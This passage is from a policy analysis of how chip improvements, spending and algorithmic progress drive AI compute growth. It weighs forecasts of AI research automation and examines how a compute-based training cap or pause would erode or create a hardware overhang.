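If chips would otherwise improve at the long-run rate of 32 percent a year, the shares fall to 18, 11, 7 and 5 percent. With a loss of 10 percent, five years of progress would take a little over five and a half years.

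A leading company could make up for some of the loss by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the working supply at the end of 2025, and that the top five developers together probably used less than half. A company that raised its share from an eighth to half would have four times as much computing power without better chips. That equals five years of hardware progress at the long-run rate, though only one company could do it.

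Small losses of computing power also delay AI less than people tend to expect. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains that each step in capability requires multiplying the computing power used for the last. If computing power grows fivefold a year, a developer that lost half its chips would fall only about five months behind.

But spending can't grow like this for long. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calculates that if the fivefold trend continued to 2030, developers could train models with roughly 3,000 times as much computing power. Better chips would contribute a factor of about 7 over those five years, so spending would have to grow about 400-fold. A training run that costs $500 million now would then cost $200 billion. Spending shows little sign of slowing yet. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that spending on computing is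 growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

Once spending slows, better chips will account for much more of the growth in computing power. If spending grows by 15 percent a year, as in the scenarios for 2036, and chips improve by 32 percent a year, computing power grows by 52 percent a year. Two-thirds of that growth comes from better chips. A freeze on chip progress would cut the growth rate to 15 percent.

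### How fast does software improve?

Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The range is wide partly because the estimates measure different things.

The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which covers models from 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Even within that scope, the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 64 on updated data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources that put the halving time at between six and eight months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one is a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and another is based on what companies charge for using models rather than the cost of training them.

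The figure of 60 comes from *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025). Scher, who also led the MIRI treaty draft, took a series of scores on a benchmark index and found the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each score with the least training. The estimated yearly reduction in training ranged from 2 times at one score to about 30,000 times at another, with a median of 16 and a weighted average of 57. Critics objected that newer models may be tuned to do well on benchmarks, and that a few inefficient models might be driving the result. When Scher removed two of those models, the average fell only to 44 and the median did not change. Scher expects the true rate to be about 20 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that it is between 2 and 200.

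This work measures how fast developers can repeat what a leading model has already done. Unlike the leader, they can train a small model on a large model's answers. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's ability with 3 percent of the training computation. The method doesn't help the leader reach a level nobody has reached before. The high estimates are therefore the better guide to how quickly a training cap would erode, and the lower ones to how quickly the best models improve.

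The data are poor for either purpose. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models with older ones they matched using less computation, and finds that the computation needed fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 a year. The median is about 10, but the paper calls the method quite unreliable. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out a month after xAI's Grok 4 and matched it with about a fifth of the training computation. If that rate continued for a year, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

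Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that AI software becomes 10 times as efficient each year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50 times. It also explains why this rate is puzzling. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years apart, so the newer model's software should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. Better training data probably accounts for much of the gain. That fits Gundlach's low estimate, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, of about 1.6 times a year when the data and model size stay the same.

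### Do better algorithms need more computing power?

The shares in the first table assume that software would improve just as fast if chips stopped improving. The best evidence against this comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers undid a small modern language model's improvements one at a time to see how much each had contributed. Most contributed less than a factor of two, and all the changes they tested contributed less than a factor of ten combined. Ho's estimate implies a factor of 22,000 from 2012 to 2023.

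Most of the missing gain seems to come from one invention that works better the more computing power it gets. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM after 2017. By Epoch AI's reading of the experiments, a transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Gundlach and colleagues extended the line to about 10²², the scale of notable models in 2023, and got a factor of 352. A better way of dividing computation between model size and training data added 3.7, and everything else they counted added 2.6:

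352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400.

Developers made much of this algorithmic progress by scaling up the transformer, an idea they already had. If their computing power had stopped growing in 2017, they would have missed most of the later gain from it. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power, including legal ones, might slow algorithmic progress substantially.

The extrapolation is long, however, because the largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ operations. Epoch AI also notes that models improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training computation. Better data explains this improvement more easily than scale does.

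Researchers also need computing power to find new algorithms. Training the final models may take only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing, and much of the rest goes to experiments. Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale, so researchers have to test them at large scale too. A chip freeze would make each increase in the size of these experiments more expensive, though companies could still run them by buying more of the existing chips.

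### What the forecasts say about a slowdown

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a model comparable to a human brain, and when someone could afford it. Cotra assumed that computing per dollar would double every 2.5 years, that spending would double every two years, and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two or three years. On those assumptions, chips supplied about 30 percent of the combined growth, and the median forecast was 2050. The hardware assumption has held up well, matching the long-run trend. Algorithms have improved and spending has grown much faster than Cotra assumed, and underestimating algorithmic progress alone may have made the forecast more than a decade too late.

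If chip speeds stopped growing by 2030, AI developers would need far more chips and money to keep up the trend, according to a 2023 article in Asterisk. Developers have obtained a great deal of money since then.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give the clearest estimates of a delay in years. They forecast the time horizon, a measure from the research nonprofit METR. It is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled every seven months. Their model has two parts:

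Y = F(A × C) and dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Y is the time horizon, A is the efficiency of the algorithms, C is the computation used for training and E is the computation used for experiments. A positive β means new ideas get harder to find. A eventually grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If C and E grow together, the growth rate of the time horizon is then a constant multiple of the growth rate of computing power, so halving the growth rate of computing power also halves that of the time horizon.

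A test of this compared models of different sizes from the same family, which share their algorithms. In the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, the time horizon rose with training computation in nearly a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as the theoretical model requires, though it flattened a little at the top.

They then used OpenAI's projections, in which growth in computing power slows from about 2028. AI that can do month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability would then arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require comes after the slowdown. If the flattening at the top is real, the delays grow, from two years to seven for week-long tasks.

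These delays come from slower spending, with chips still improving on trend. The same model gives a smaller delay for a freeze in chip progress. Chips supply about 24 percent of the growth in training computation, so four years of progress would take about 5.3 years, a delay of 15 months. If spending growth had already slowed to 15 percent a year, the freeze would remove two-thirds of the growth in computation, and four years of progress would take nearly 12.

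Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model rules out an important possibility, that AI systems could do so much research that software improves rapidly on the same chips. Including human researchers in the model changes the result only slightly, so that halving the growth of computing power cuts the growth of the time horizon by 45 percent instead of 50. But AI researchers could have a larger effect, because they could multiply much faster than human staff, who grow by perhaps 60 percent a year.

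METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) includes that possibility. Its equation for software progress is

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β),

where S is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, C is now all computing power, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. As f rises from 50 to 99 percent, the bracket grows 50-fold, because people need to do only the last hundredth of the work. That can outweigh a large loss of computing power. The model already assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then by a factor that falls gradually from 2 to 1.25. Even so, AI can do 99 percent of AI research in 2032 in the median run. How quickly tasks become automatic and how fast ideas run out affect the date most. The balance between labour and computing power matters much less.

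AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also lets growth in computing power slow as companies run into limits on chips, money and energy. In most of its simulations, more than half of the progress comes from software. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, expected AI to take over all coding at a leading company by mid-2032. Epoch AI's GATE model, which also simulates the wider economy, predicts human-level AI in 2034.

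Many forecasters have since moved to earlier dates, partly because of a METR report from November 2026. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Cotra, who now works at METR, said that some evidence naively implies extreme superintelligence within a year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of full automation of AI research in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%.

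If they are right, a ban on better chips would come too late to matter much. After two years, developers would have 1.49² ≈ 2.2 times less computing power than they would have had without the ban. With software improving tenfold a year, developers would make up the difference in about four months.

There are good reasons to doubt such early dates. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites OpenAI's records of its own work, in which the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. A shortage of computing power may also hold AI researchers back. A software explosion requires each doubling of total research effort to more than double software efficiency. Epoch AI calls this plausible but leans against it, because past progress relied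 heavily on bigger training runs. The longer AI takes to automate its own research, the more a chip freeze would delay AI progress.

### How a training cap erodes

Better chips also make a training cap harder to enforce. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, need about two years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen chips four times as fast would need six months. The faster cluster would break the rule, because the rule limits computing power rather than the number of chips. But it would take up no more space than the H100 cluster, and after five years of progress at the long-run rate it would cost no more.

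Better software reduces the computation that a dangerous model requires. Scher and colleagues estimate that OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss-120B with about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times the limit. If software improves threefold a year, developers could train an equally capable model within the limit after a year and a half, or after seven months if it improves 16-fold a year.

The table shows how long 16 chips running at full speed would take to train such a model if chips improve by 32 percent a year at the same price and software improves threefold a year.

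| Years after the agreement | Only chips improve | Only software improves | Both improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| 1 | 7.6 years | 3.3 years | 2.5 years |
| 3 | 4.3 years | 4.4 months | 2 months |
| 5 | 2.5 years | 15 days | 4 days |

Stopping research on algorithms would protect the cap far better than stopping research on chips. If chip research stopped but software kept improving, 16 chips could train the model in 15 days after five years instead of four, so the freeze would give inspectors only about one extra year. As *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out, inspectors would have to monitor more and more of the world's computing power, or start with a large share of it. Barnett expects limits based on computing power to become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card can ever train a dangerous model.

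The threefold rate could be too high or too low. If the transformer experiments are a good guide, software improves more slowly for people limited to small clusters, so the cap would last longer. But violators might progress much faster at first by copying from existing models. If the cap worked, though, nobody would be training better models for them to copy.

### Would a pause store up a sudden jump?

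A common objection to pausing AI training is that chips would keep improving during the pause. When it ended, developers could use all the extra computing power at once, and AI might advance in months as much as it otherwise would have in years. People who work on AI policy call this stored-up computing power a hardware overhang. Such a sudden advance would be dangerous because nobody would have had a chance to study the models in between.

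The problem affects current proposals. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes the proposal as a pause of a couple of years in frontier research that leaves room for more data centres to spread the benefits of existing AI. If the world's stock of AI chips kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would be almost seven times as large after two years. With a freeze on chip improvement, it would be about three times as large.

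The difference is larger over a longer pause. In the scenarios for 2036, the world's AI computing power grows 110-fold in ten years if current trends continue, 14-fold under a ban on chip research and about 3-fold under a production cap. After the pause, a developer with the same share of the world's AI computing power as today could start a training run larger by the same factor. A research ban would therefore avoid much of the hardware overhang but not all of it, because fabs would keep making the old chips.

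A pause would not restrict work on software. If researchers kept improving algorithms threefold a year on small models, the gain over ten years would be about 59,000-fold. The actual gain would probably be much smaller, because they could not test their ideas at scale. But some of those ideas might turn out to be far more valuable on large clusters, as the transformer did, and developers would discover this only after the pause ended.

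Supporters of a pause can reply that AI would be no more capable just after the pause ended than it would have been by then without one, and that society would have had extra years to prepare. Governments could also raise the limit in steps, so that developers used the stored-up computing power gradually. That would need the same inspectors and political agreement as the pause itself, just when companies had the most to gain from ending the limit.

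Ideas for better chips that build up during a freeze are a less dangerous overhang than chips already installed, because developers can start a training run on installed chips within days, while a new manufacturing process takes years to bring into production.
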